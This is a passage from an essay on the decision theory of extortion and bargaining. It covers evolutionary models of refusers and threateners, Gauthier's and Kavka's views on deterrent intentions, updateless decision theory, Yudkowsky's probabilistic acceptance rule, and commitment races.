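Other preferences can also work as commitments. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, study agents who group different payoffs into one category and are indifferent among them. Their example is a car buyer who treats a price of $20,000 as just as bad as $22,000, and both as worse than $16,000, hoping for an offer near the lowest figure. A target of extortion could similarly treat losing 10 and losing 20 as equally unacceptable. It would then gain nothing by complying, even without any particular dislike of submitting. Halpern and colleagues imagine people forming such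 categories over a long period, as they learn how others respond to them.

The approach also applies to threateners. An unconditional threatener gets as much from compliers as a strategic one does, but it loses 5 whenever it meets a visible refuser, whom a strategic threatener would have left alone. If refusers are common, unconditional threateners should become rarer. But if targets refused strategic threateners and gave in to unconditional ones, they would lose 10 instead of 20 to each unconditional threatener, and unconditional threateners would multiply because they would collect 10 where strategic ones get nothing. Refusers who refuse everyone lose more in the short run but help keep ε low.

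### When dispositions are hidden

Now suppose threateners cannot tell refusers from compliers and know only that a share r of targets are refusers. By the earlier calculation, strategic threateners threaten everyone if r is below 2/3 and nobody if it is above.

| What threateners know | Refuser's average | Complier's average | When refusing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each target's type | −20ε | −10 | ε below 1/2 |
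| Only the share of refusers, which is below 2/3 | −20 | −10 | Never |
| Only the share of refusers, which is above 2/3 | −20ε | −10ε | Never |

Refusers do worse than compliers whenever anyone makes threats. If r is above 2/3, strategic threateners leave everyone alone. Compliers share this protection but lose less than refusers when an unconditional threatener turns up. If material payoff decides which preferences spread, the share of refusers will fall. Once it drops below 2/3, strategic threateners return and the share falls faster. The population ends up made up of compliers who each lose 10, and everyone is worse off than before.

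If nobody can see an agent's preferences, those preferences affect its material payoff only through what it does. An agent that takes the materially best action against the population around it will do at least as well as any other, so preferences that lead to worse actions become rarer. The population can then settle only where nearly everyone's behaviour is a best reply to everyone else's, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Halpern and colleagues similarly find that when players with coarse preferences have almost no chance of observing each other's categories, those categories can lead only to Nash equilibria.

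The argument assumes that the population is large, so that harming one rival does not noticeably improve an agent's relative position, and that agents meet at random. It also assumes that agents who care only about material payoff appear from time to time, because otherwise there would be nobody to replace the refusers. Finally, it assumes that neither past behaviour nor any visible sign reveals an agent's type.

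Deterrence is still possible under these assumptions, because the extortion game still has its second Nash equilibrium, the one without threats. If ε is 0 and more than two thirds of targets are refusers, refusers and compliers both get 0, so neither type has an advantage. But nothing keeps the share of refusers above 2/3. It could drift below that by chance, and even a few unconditional threateners would push it down steadily.

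### Imperfect signals and faked anger

Real threateners usually know something about their targets. Frank's model of honesty, as described in 鵜野's review, deals with this intermediate case. In the model, honest people never cheat a partner, and dishonest people always do when they can. Two people can form a risky joint venture or a safe one. The risky venture gives two honest partners 3 each and two dishonest partners 2 each. If one partner cheats the other, the cheat gets 4 and the victim 1. The safe venture gives each partner 2, whoever the partners are.

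Each person gives off a signal, such as a facial expression or tone of voice, that is partly random. In the worked example, honest people's signals average 3 and dishonest people's average 2, and both vary by up to 2 in either direction. A signal above 4 can therefore come only from an honest person, and a signal below 1 only from a dishonest one. Everyone wants a partner with a high signal, so people end up with partners whose signals are close to their own.

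If honest people are very rare, only the 14 per cent of honest people with signals above 4 can safely form risky ventures together. These ventures raise the honest average to about 2.14, while dishonest people get 2. If dishonest people are very rare, almost everyone trusts almost everyone. The 86 per cent of dishonest people with signals above 1 find honest partners and cheat them, so dishonest people average about 3.7, while honest people get 3. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so the population settles on a mixture of the two.

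The same signals have the opposite effect in the extortion game. Suppose refusers give off the signals of Frank's honest people, compliers give off the signals of his dishonest people, and there are no unconditional threateners. If refusers are very rare, threateners threaten everyone except the 14 per cent of refusers whom nobody could mistake for compliers. Refusers then average about −17 and compliers −10. If almost everyone is a refuser, threateners threaten only the 14 per cent of compliers whom nobody could mistake for refusers. Refusers then get 0 and compliers average −1.4.

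So refusers do better as they become more common. Honest people give up the profit from cheating in every risky venture, however many other honest people there are, whereas refusers lose only when somebody threatens them, and they receive fewer threats as their numbers grow. A dislike of submitting might therefore never spread in a population of compliers, although it would survive if it were already common. It could spread from a small start only if threateners recognized more than half of all refusers. Once it is common, this weak signal is enough to preserve it, provided that fewer than about one in eight threateners are unconditional.

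Compliers also have a reason to fake the signal. According to 鵜野, it has to come involuntarily with the emotion, since anyone can claim to have a conscience, and opportunists must lose something by copying it. Suppose a complier can imitate a refuser's anger perfectly but loses k per encounter by doing so. As long as anger deters strategic threateners, a refuser averages −20ε and an imitator −10ε − k, so faking is better if k is less than 10ε.

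When ε is 0.1 and the demand is for 10 units, faking anger convincingly is worthwhile only if the faker gives up less than 1 unit to do it. So anger can deter threats even if people can fake it, provided that fakers give up a little more than the extra losses refusers suffer from unconditional threateners. If they give up less than that, fakers multiply until they make up more than a third of the people who look angry. Strategic threateners then start threatening those people too, and anger no longer protects anyone.

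People can evidently produce the signal on purpose. In an experiment by Reed and DeScioli, an actress who made an outrageous demand received larger offers when she looked angry. Words can have some of the same effect, since stated threats deterred other players in an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues.

### Small groups and the evolution of spite

Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, prove that a preference for punishing unfair offers in the ultimatum game is evolutionarily successful in small groups, even though the players are anonymous and their preferences are hidden.

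Suppose six players play the deterrence game, each playing once in each role with each of the other five, and nobody knows who will punish. Five of them accept a Grab and one punishes it, so grabbing is profitable and everyone does it. As first mover, the punisher gets 17 from each of the others, and as second mover it gets nothing, for a total of 85. As first mover, each of the others gets 17 from four players and nothing from the punisher, and as second mover gets 3 from each of five players, for a total of 83. The punisher finishes ahead of everyone else, even though it would have earned 100 by accepting. If the group's members compete only with each other, punishers will become more common.

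In a group of n, taking one unit from another member lowers the average of the agent's rivals by 1/(n − 1). Competition within the group therefore favours the same choices as spite with a weight of 1/(n − 1). Punishing a Grab requires a weight above 3/17, so it gives an advantage in groups of up to six. Refusing extortion requires a weight above 2/3, so it gives an advantage only in a group of two. If members also compete with outsiders, the advantage shrinks or disappears, because outsiders lose nothing when the punisher hurts another member.

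Punishers also change how the others behave. Once three of the six are punishers, they make up three of the five possible partners, or 60 per cent, for a member who accepts Grabs. This is just above the level at which grabbing stops being profitable, so that member begins to share if it knows how many punishers there are. With four punishers, everyone shares and nobody has to punish. Huck and Oechssler likewise conclude that players in their model split the money equally because they rightly fear rejection, not out of fairness or altruism.

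In biology, a spiteful act is one that harms both the organism that performs it and another organism. The term doesn't imply that the organism wants anyone to suffer. In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) mention reports of spite in bacteria, parasitoid wasps and red fire ants. They also list conditions that earlier studies found to favour it, including small populations and negative assortment, which means that individuals meet others unlike themselves more often than by chance. Negative assortment favours spite because the harm then falls mostly on competitors that lack the spiteful trait.

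Patra and colleagues add a resource that can be depleted. An owner repeatedly offers another individual either half of what they harvest together or only 5 per cent, and the other individual demands either a large or a small share. If a low offer meets a high demand, there is no harvest and both get nothing, which Patra and colleagues classify as a spiteful outcome. Each harvest depletes the resource, while a failed negotiation gives it time to grow back. The simulations follow populations of 10 to 100 of each kind, with occasional mutations, for 100,000 generations.

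When the resource grows quickly, fair splits are common and spite is rare. When it grows slowly, spite dominates while the resource is depleted. Negotiations then fail, which lets the resource recover. The players then tend to agree on equal splits, and their harvests deplete it again. In large populations with a slowly growing resource, spite first becomes more frequent and then slightly less frequent as the players become more likely to meet again.

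These results provide little evidence about whether a preference for others' losses would evolve. The individuals in the model have no preferences. They follow simple rules for replying to the other player's last move, and those rules spread or die out according to their payoffs. When a negotiation fails, both players lose their share of a small harvest, but a larger harvest becomes possible next time. Over many rounds, refusing can therefore increase an individual's total payoff, even if it has no interest in harming anyone. Patra and colleagues explain rejections in the abundant state as a way to build a reputation for toughness.

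Population structure also affects whether generosity evolves. Schank and Miller, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026), simulate populations inspired by human hunter-gatherers. Proposers evolve to offer more than responders would insist on only if the population is divided into groups and there is a minimum interval between births. These results suggest that models of one large, well-mixed population, like the calculations for hidden types above, may be a poor guide to how human attitudes to unfair offers arose.

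### The cost of backing down

In most bargaining, both sides can make demands, and a dislike of giving in can affect whether they agree and how much each side gets. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) says that Crawford's 1982 work was the first to formalize Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle to convince others that one is committed. A simple model of this kind shows how the dislike can benefit the agent who has it.

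Two bargainers, A and B, have one unit to divide, and each announces a demand. If the demands are compatible, each gets what it asked for. If they add up to more than one unit, the two negotiate, and each suffers a penalty of k for every unit by which it settles below its announced demand. Someone who demands z and settles for x therefore has a utility of

x − k(z − x)

The penalty could be damage to the agent's reputation or how much the agent hates backing down. Suppose both sides get zero if they fail to agree, and the negotiation leads to the division with the highest product of their utilities. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of how two people will divide a gain.

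When both have demanded too much, moving a small amount from B to A raises A's utility by 1 + k times that amount, because A gains the amount itself and avoids the penalty on it. B loses utility in the same way, according to its own k. The product is highest when A's proportional gain from such a move equals B's proportional loss. In equilibrium, this leads the two to make demands that exactly use up the unit, in proportion to 1 + k for each of them:

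A's share = (1 + A's k) / (2 + A's k + B's k)

If neither agent minds backing down, each gets half. If A minds (k = 1) and B does not (k = 0), A gets two thirds. A cannot gain by demanding more than this. If it demanded 0.8 while B still asked for a third, they would settle on 0.7 for A, and the penalty would reduce A's utility to 0.6. In equilibrium A never backs down, so it benefits from the penalty without incurring it.

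If both have a k of 1, each again gets half, so the dislike brings no advantage when both parties share it equally. It also does no harm, because this model assumes that the bargainers know each other's k and can still negotiate after demanding too much, which two people with absolute commitments could not do.

Pei's own model allows for that kind of conflict. In each period, two players divide a unit of surplus. Each can either stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. If they make incompatible commitments, the surplus is lost. If one player commits and the other is flexible, the committed player gets its demand. If both are flexible, they follow a default division.

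When the players' behaviour cannot change the default, neither has a reason to commit to less than everything. Suppose the default is half each, utility is proportional to the share received, and committing lowers a player's utility by 0.05. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each demands everything 90 per cent of the time. They destroy the surplus in 81 per cent of periods and average 0.05 each, compared with 0.5 each if both stayed flexible. In other equilibria, one player always demands everything and the other gives way. A player that is stubborn by temperament couldn't give way, even if it knew that the other player was just as stubborn.

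The outcome can be much better if each agreement becomes the default for later periods. A player that concedes once then weakens its later position, so it has more to lose by conceding, but also more reason to protect an equal division. Pei proves that if the players are patient and the cost of committing is low enough, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half in almost every period. They still have to demand everything occasionally. If a player expected the other always to demand half, it would stay flexible to avoid the cost of committing, and the other could then take the whole surplus and make that division the default.

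## Refusing threats by policy, without disliking submission

An agent that cares only about material payoff doesn't dislike submitting in itself, so no such dislike can make refusal attractive once a threat has arrived. If the agent has a good reason to refuse, that reason can't be what refusing will cause from then on. Several philosophers and decision theorists think the agent can still have a good reason to refuse, but they disagree about where the reason comes from, and therefore about which threats to refuse.

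### Constrained maximization

In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) explains his view with promises before he turns to threats. He adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One has crops to harvest next week and the other a week later, and both would do better harvesting together than alone. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida. Once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would be a pure loss to him. The neighbour sees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

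Gauthier thinks a rational farmer would avoid this result by being a constrained maximizer, a concept from his *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As MacIntosh summarizes the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this yields the highest utility one can in practice get from dealing with them. Once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier therefore counts an act as rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

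The farmer returns his neighbour's help because people who reason as he does get help with their harvests. His preferences stay the same, and he doesn't need to like his neighbour or care about keeping his word. If the same argument worked for threats, a target could refuse them without disliking submission.

### Can a rational agent intend to refuse?

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, gives a reason to think such a policy wouldn't work. He considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably detect a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka draws three paradoxical conclusions. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and morally good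 agent can't form that intention. It can therefore be right for such an agent to try to corrupt himself so that he can form it.

Kavka argues that a rational, good agent can't form the intention to retaliate, since a person rationally intends an act only if he is disposed to do it because of how he sees the reasons for it. The leader of this nation knows that after an attack he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. He isn't moral if he doesn't accept these reasons as conclusive, and he isn't rational if he accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway. He could grit his teeth and swear to retaliate, but Kavka thinks he would only be trying to form the intention.

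Kavka's reasons are moral, but material losses raise the same problem. A target of extortion knows that it will be better off complying once the threat arrives. If this is a conclusive reason to comply, a rational target can't intend to refuse. Kavka mentions a small country that deters invasion because it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. Having this disposition serves the country's aims, although acting on it would not.

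The self-corruption Kavka describes would turn the agent into someone who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives, and such a person has no difficulty intending to retaliate. If Kavka is right, a target that doesn't dislike submitting can't become a refuser just by deciding to. It must either acquire the dislike or find an external device, such as the contracts and locks Schelling describes.

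The philosopher David Lewis (1984) takes Kavka's side in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. He holds that forming the intention and carrying it out are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He sees no inconsistency in telling someone to form an intention today and not to fulfil it tomorrow.

In a footnote, Lewis considers an argument that would blur the difference between refusing by policy and refusing out of dislike. An intention seems to be partly a desire, so giving yourself an intention to retaliate would also give you a desire to retaliate, which you would satisfy by retaliating. Lewis replies that if the new desire doesn't fit with your other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it doesn't serve your desires taken as a whole. If intentions are partly desires, an agent that resolved to refuse extortion would have acquired a small preference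 for refusing.

### Gauthier's answer, and his retreat

Gauthier answers Kavka with a puzzle that Kavka published in 1983. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day. By eight, drinking can't affect whether you get the money. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, which makes the intention hard to form, but Gauthier thinks it would be rational. He points out that it would make sense to have yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that would convince the scholar. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same million without the uncomfortable night.

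So for Gauthier, the reasons for an act can derive from the reasons for forming the intention, not only the other way round. He asks which way of deliberating makes a person's life go best, counting both the opportunities it opens up and the acts it leads to. For example, only someone who would drink the toxin can get the million.

Gauthier had used this reasoning to defend nuclear deterrence, arguing that if it was rational to make the threat, it was rational to carry it out. By 1994 he had changed his mind, because he had noticed a difference between promises and threats. A farmer has to keep his promise only after it has worked and his neighbour has helped him, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only after it has failed.

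Gauthier therefore proposed that before carrying out a commitment, an agent should compare how well its life will go if it does so with how well its life would have gone if it had never made the commitment. The farmer passes this test, since harvesting together and returning the help is better for him than harvesting alone. In Gauthier's example of a threat, two neighbours share a lane, and one threatens to let it fall into ruin if the other stops helping to maintain it. The other stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the first neighbour without a usable lane. If he had made no threat, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers. He therefore fails the test, and if he had foreseen this, he couldn't have made the threat sincerely.

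A target's resolution to refuse fails for the same reason. If the threatener makes the threat anyway, the target loses 20 by refusing. Without the resolution, it would have complied and lost 10.

Gauthier partly solved the problem with policies that cover many encounters. A firm with a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on a particular retaliation, but it can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose a target expects to meet ten threateners, nine strategic and one unconditional, all of whom can tell whether it will refuse. Without a policy, it would pay all ten and lose 100. With a policy of refusing, it loses only the 20 that the unconditional threatener destroys. Even as it suffers that loss, it is better off than it would have been without the policy, so it has good reason to refuse.

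This justification fails when the threatened harm is very large. Suppose the harm is 2,000, but only one threatener in a thousand is unconditional. Refusing then loses an average of 2 per encounter, while complying loses 10, so refusing looks much better in advance. But a target that meets a hundred threateners in its life would lose only 1,000 by complying with all of them. If one of them is unconditional, refusing loses 2,000, more than the policy could ever save. Gauthier thinks a rational agent can't sincerely adopt a policy that requires accepting such a loss. He was discussing agents who make "apocalyptic" threats, and he mentions a policy of resisting threats only in passing. For a target, though, this limit is a weakness, because strategic threateners could make their threats large enough to exceed it.

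In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that an act isn't rational just because it comes from a useful disposition. Two men live on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions from the other. The first man tries to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb. The second man's only protection is to become disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the second man to refuse and die.

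Gauthier's later versions allow the second man to hand over the coconut if his disposition has, on the whole, made his life worse. Parfit therefore adds that the disposition once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has now done him more good than harm, so he should still refuse under a test that counts past benefits. Yet if he gives up one coconut, he will soon be free. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it.

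Parfit also describes a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber will see no point in threatening him. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts come from a useful disposition, but it is hard to believe they are rational. This is a good objection to assessing dispositions as packages, but it has less force against assessing policies, which can be as specific as an agent likes. A policy of leaving the safe shut and otherwise behaving normally would protect the man just as well, if the robber could recognize it. But no such refinement helps in the coconut case, because the refusal itself kept that man free.

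### Resolute choice

Under Gauthier's test, a bad outcome can release an agent from its plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen's idea of resolute choice (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990) is stricter. A resolute chooser compares whole plans at the start, adopts the best one, and carries it out unless something happens that it had not taken into account. It does so even when it would choose differently if it considered only the current step.

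In the extortion game, backward induction rules out refusal, but a resolute target directly compares planning to refuse with planning to comply. If one threatener in ten is unconditional and the others can see what the target will do, refusing averages −2 and complying averages −10, so the target plans to refuse. When a threat comes, the target refuses because it chose this plan knowing that a threat might come.

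Gauthier thinks that someone whose threat fails learns something important, namely that making the threat was not to his advantage after all, and that carrying it out would disregard this knowledge. A resolute chooser could reply that a bet at good odds is still a good bet if it happens to lose. But this defends the original choice of plan. It doesn't show that someone who has lost should go on to lose another 10, which was Gauthier's worry.

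Resolute choice also depends on having made a plan, so a shopkeeper who has never thought about extortion before the racketeer walks in has no resolution to keep.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

According to two more recent theories, the shopkeeper can have a reason to refuse without having resolved to beforehand. Both belong to a family that Yudkowsky calls logical decision theory. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, instead compares acts by the effects they cause. Once a threat has arrived, nothing the target does can cause the threatener not to have made it, so a causal decision theorist complies.

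Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. If a threatener predicts the target by working through the target's reasoning, that reasoning runs once in the prediction and once in the target, and it must reach the same answer both times. The target therefore weighs both the consequences of giving its answer and the consequences of the threatener having predicted it. A strategic threatener makes the threat if it predicts that the target will comply, because it expects to gain, and leaves the target alone if it predicts refusal.

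Updateless decision theory ranks policies by the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything, so the arrival of a threat doesn't change the ranking. With one threatener in ten unconditional, refusing is the best policy across all the situations the target might have been in, including the nine in ten where no threat would have come. The target therefore refuses even after it has been threatened. If it instead updated on the threat, it might reason that a strategic threatener would have predicted refusal and made no threat. So if it is going to refuse, it must have met an unconditional threatener, and against one of those it does better to comply. Strategic threateners could predict this reasoning too, and would all threaten it.

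An updateless agent would answer Kavka in the same way. It would deny his assumption that the extra loss of 10 is a conclusive reason to comply, so its intention would not conflict with its reasons. Kavka and Lewis would say that the agent is wrong about its reasons, and the payoffs cannot settle who is right.

Agents like this can also use their advantage aggressively. Yudkowsky considers an ultimatum game over $10 in which the proposer follows causal decision theory and can simulate an updateless responder. The responder's best policy is to reject every offer below $9, because the proposer will discover this and do best by offering $9. The reasoning that protects a target from extortion would therefore also allow it to take $9 of a $10 gift.

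When both players reason this way, it is unclear what either should do. If each tries to do what it would have committed to in advance, the proposer wants to commit to offering $1 and the responder to accepting only $9. Yudkowsky says nobody has derived a formal solution from first principles.

### Yudkowsky's acceptance rule

Yudkowsky has proposed an informal solution, first in private discussion. It starts from a division that the responder considers fair, which he takes to be $5 each. The Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution to what they produce together, is one way to arrive at that figure. The solution doesn't depend on that method, and it doesn't show that $5 is fair.

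The responder has reason to avoid two simple policies. If it accepted every offer, proposers would give it as little as possible. If it rejected everything below $5, two people with slightly different ideas of fairness, say $5 and $4.99, would both get nothing. Yudkowsky's responder instead accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer q with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

For an offer of $4, 5/(10 − 4) is 0.833, and raising it to the power 1.01 gives an acceptance probability of about 0.832. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so his expected gain is 6 × 0.832, or $4.99. The responder's is 4 × 0.832, or $3.33. (Yudkowsky gives $4.98 and $3.32 because he rounds the probability to 83 per cent first.) The proposer would have got $5 for certain by offering $5, so he loses about a cent on average by offering $4 instead.

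| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

If the power were exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 whatever he offered, and would have no reason to make a fair offer. The extra 0.01 makes each lower offer slightly worse for him. A larger power would deter low offers more strongly but waste more money when people honestly disagree. With a power of 2, for example, the responder would accept $4 only 69 per cent of the time, and its expected gain would fall from $3.33 to $2.78.

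Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can both capture all the available gains and give people no incentive to misrepresent what they want. Yudkowsky offered the rule in response, aiming to give up as little of the gains as possible without creating that incentive.

The margin is so thin that a few generous responders could remove it. If a proposer can't tell who follows the rule, and one responder in a hundred accepts anything, offering $3 earns him slightly more than $5 on average, so he should offer everyone $3. Yudkowsky notices a version of this problem and suggests that it might justify treating low offers more harshly.

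The same idea works in the extortion game, where a threat stops being profitable once the chance of refusal exceeds two thirds. If the target refused 70 per cent of the time, the threatener's average payoff would be −0.5. Against an unconditional threatener, the target would lose 17 on average, compared with 20 if it always refused.

The saving is greater when the demand is small. If the threatener demands 1 and would still lose 5 by carrying out a threat that costs the target 20, a one in five chance of refusal is enough to deter it. A target with this policy loses 4.8 on average against an unconditional threatener, so the policy beats always paying if fewer than about 21 per cent of threateners are unconditional. Always refusing beats always paying only if that share is below 5 per cent.

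A dislike of submitting doesn't naturally produce this behaviour, because a target facing a demand for 10 would be willing to randomize only if its penalty s were exactly 10. But a policy of partial refusal has its own drawbacks. The target has to know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, and the threatener has to know the target's odds of refusing, which it can't learn from a single refusal.

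### Threateners that can't be deterred

So far the other side has responded to what it expects the agent to do. A harder test is a device that always demands $9, or a person who committed to that demand before thinking about the responder. Nothing the responder does will change the device's offer of $1. Accepting gains $1, while following Yudkowsky's rule gains 55 cents on average, and a causal decision theorist would say that the responder wastes the other 45 cents.

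Yudkowsky also considers the reverse case, in which a robot responder rejects every offer below $9. He thinks that if somebody designed the robot, a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time. If people always gave in to simple devices, others could profit by building one or turning themselves into one. But he wouldn't apply the rule to natural obstacles. A farmer shouldn't turn down a harvest because the field yielded an "unfair" amount of grain, since refusing it won't make fields yield more.

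The right response therefore depends on why the device exists. Suppose a responder can't tell devices that people built to exploit responders like it from devices that would demand $9 anyway. If it always accepts, people build the exploitative devices and it gets $1 every time. If it follows the rule and the builders know this, they offer $5 instead, and the responder averages 55 cents only from the devices that would demand $9 anyway. The rule is better for the responder unless those devices make up more than about 90 per cent of the total.

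That calculation justifies a policy over many possible encounters. If the responder knows the device would have been there anyway, the calculation supports accepting the dollar, as with the field. An intermediate case is a device built to exploit people who give in, whose maker never considered whether it might encounter someone who doesn't. This responder's policy had no influence on the maker, but the policies of responders in general did. Whether to refuse then depends on how far the responder should treat its own choice as determining what others like it do, which Yudkowsky's rule doesn't specify.

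Motive also separates threats from ordinary enforcement. A bank usually gains by repossessing a house after missed payments, whether or not its warning had any effect. Refusing to pay wouldn't deter the bank, so an agent with a good policy against threats would still pay its mortgage.

### Races to commit

If commitment brings an advantage, both sides may hurry to commit first. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, model players who can make irrevocable commitments that depend on each other's commitments. Programs on a public blockchain make this possible, because everyone can read them and nobody can stop them. They find that committing first is generally an advantage. In one of their examples, one player has a coin and the other can trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin, because the threat isn't credible.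 If the other player can commit to annihilation unless she gets the coin, the owner hands it over.

One party can also commit to punishing another's commitment. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a prime minister who learns that the enemy will read her letter and attack if it orders retaliation. A threatener could likewise commit to harming anyone who adopts a policy of refusing threats.

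They call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, in any order. The extortion game is not resilient, because its outcome depends on who commits first. Each side therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before considering what sort of opponent it might meet. If both do, the result may be the worst outcome for both.

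One reply is that an agent can ignore who committed first. A responder following Yudkowsky's rule accepts an offer of $1 with the same 55 per cent probability whether the proposer committed last year or can still change his mind, so the proposer gains nothing by committing early. But a threatener can also adopt a policy of ignoring what the other side has decided. The table shows the payoffs when each side chooses a policy for the extortion game, with the threatener's payoff first.

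| | Target refuses everyone | Target gives in only to unconditional threateners |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens only if it expects to gain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener threatens regardless | −5, −20 | 10, −10 |

If the target refuses everyone, the threatener does best to threaten only when it expects to gain. If the threatener threatens regardless, the target does best to give in. Both combinations are Nash equilibria, and neither side can bring about the one it prefers by reasoning about the payoffs. Each side benefits if the other adapts to its policy, so they now compete over who adapts rather than who acts first.

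A second reply, to the danger of committing too soon, is that an agent can adopt a policy and still revise it when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. Suppose a target decides to refuse everyone because it believes that one threatener in ten is unconditional. It then realizes that many threateners are acting on religious vows, which had never occurred to it, and that the true share is six in ten. Refusing now averages −12 and complying −10, so the target would have decided to comply if it had thought of this at the start. It can change its policy for that reason without becoming an agent that gives in whenever a threat arrives. But threateners could then gain by taking vows or by persuading targets that vows are common.

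Partial refusal also makes a collision less damaging. A proposer who has committed to keeping $9 and a responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule still reach agreement more than half the time, whereas two agents with absolute, conflicting commitments never would. This doesn't stop agents from entering commitment races, because they may still hope to meet someone who gives in.

### Where causal reasoning is enough

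Jesse Clifton, who has written on commitment and bargaining, objects that much of what people credit to functional decision theory can be explained without a new theory. If someone convinces others that he probably won't give in, they can conclude from an ordinary expected value calculation that they shouldn't threaten him. The calculation is the same whether he is updateless, resolute, furious or lying.

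The objection is right about the threatener, so successful deterrence is no evidence that the target used a special decision theory. Causal reasoning can also explain why targets refuse threats in order to protect a reputation, or visibly commit to refusing before a threat arrives, since both deter threateners.

The theories disagree when none of these explanations applies. Suppose a target has just received a threat, no device binds it, nobody will learn how it responds, and it cares only about material payoff. Strategic threateners could predict what it would do. In the first three cases below, the harm is 20 and one threatener in ten is unconditional. In the last, the harm is 2,000, one threatener in a thousand is unconditional, and the target's policy covers a hundred encounters.

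| Theory | One encounter, no earlier plan | One encounter, after resolving to refuse | Last of ten encounters, under a policy of refusing | Harm of 2,000, under a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Comply | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| Gauthier's 1994 view | Comply | Comply | Refuse | Comply |
| Resolute choice | Comply | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless decision theory | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

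Lewis would agree with the causal decision theorist about every one of these acts, but would add that it may have been right to form the intention to refuse. Everyone in this dispute can accept that visible refusers do better on average. They disagree about whether that average gives someone a reason to refuse when she already knows she is one of the unlucky ones.

For an agent that foresees threats and can easily bind itself, the disagreement rarely matters, since a causal decision theorist would commit in advance to refusing. It matters more for an agent that others can predict before it can prepare. A threatener might study how a target reasons and decide whether to threaten it before the target knows that the threatener exists. A causal decision theorist learns of this too late to influence the prediction, so she complies, as a threatener who understands her will have expected. An updateless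 target would refuse, so a strategic threatener who predicted this correctly would not have made the threat.

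## Whether a dislike of submitting is a legitimate preference

A causal decision theorist who hates giving in can refuse extortion without any special theory of choice, as long as her hatred legitimately counts among her preferences. There are four possible objections to counting it. The first is that the preference is incoherent, so no utility function could contain it. The second is that it is coherent but irrational to hold, for instance because it rests on a mistake. The third is that she would disown it if she thought it over. The fourth accepts that the preference is rational and truly hers, but denies that it should carry weight in moral or political decisions. A preference can withstand some of these objections and not others. For example, a sadist's desires may be consistent, free of factual error and important to him, and still give nobody a reason to satisfy them.

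### Having given in as part of an outcome

In an ordinary choice, a target with a submission aversion of 12 would rather lose 10 than 15, and 15 than 20. But when a threatener demands 10 and will otherwise destroy 20, the target refuses and loses 20. If outcomes are only amounts of loss, these preferences are circular and so violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Hardly any decision theorist disputes this requirement.

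The circle disappears if losing 10 by complying with a threat is a different outcome from losing 10 in any other way. The target then ranks four outcomes. From best to worst, they are losing 10 in some other way, losing 15, losing 20, and losing 10 by complying, which the penalty lowers to −22.

This repair is common in decision theory. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest may take one of two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices look circular until the description of each outcome includes whether he was rude.

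The guest's preferences are menu-dependent, meaning that the value of an option depends on what else is available. A submission-averse target differs slightly, because she cares about how the menu came about. Suppose a flood leaves a shopkeeper with a choice between spending 10 on pumps and losing 20 in ruined stock. She faces the same two losses as a target of extortion, but she buys the pumps without hesitation because nobody is forcing her to.

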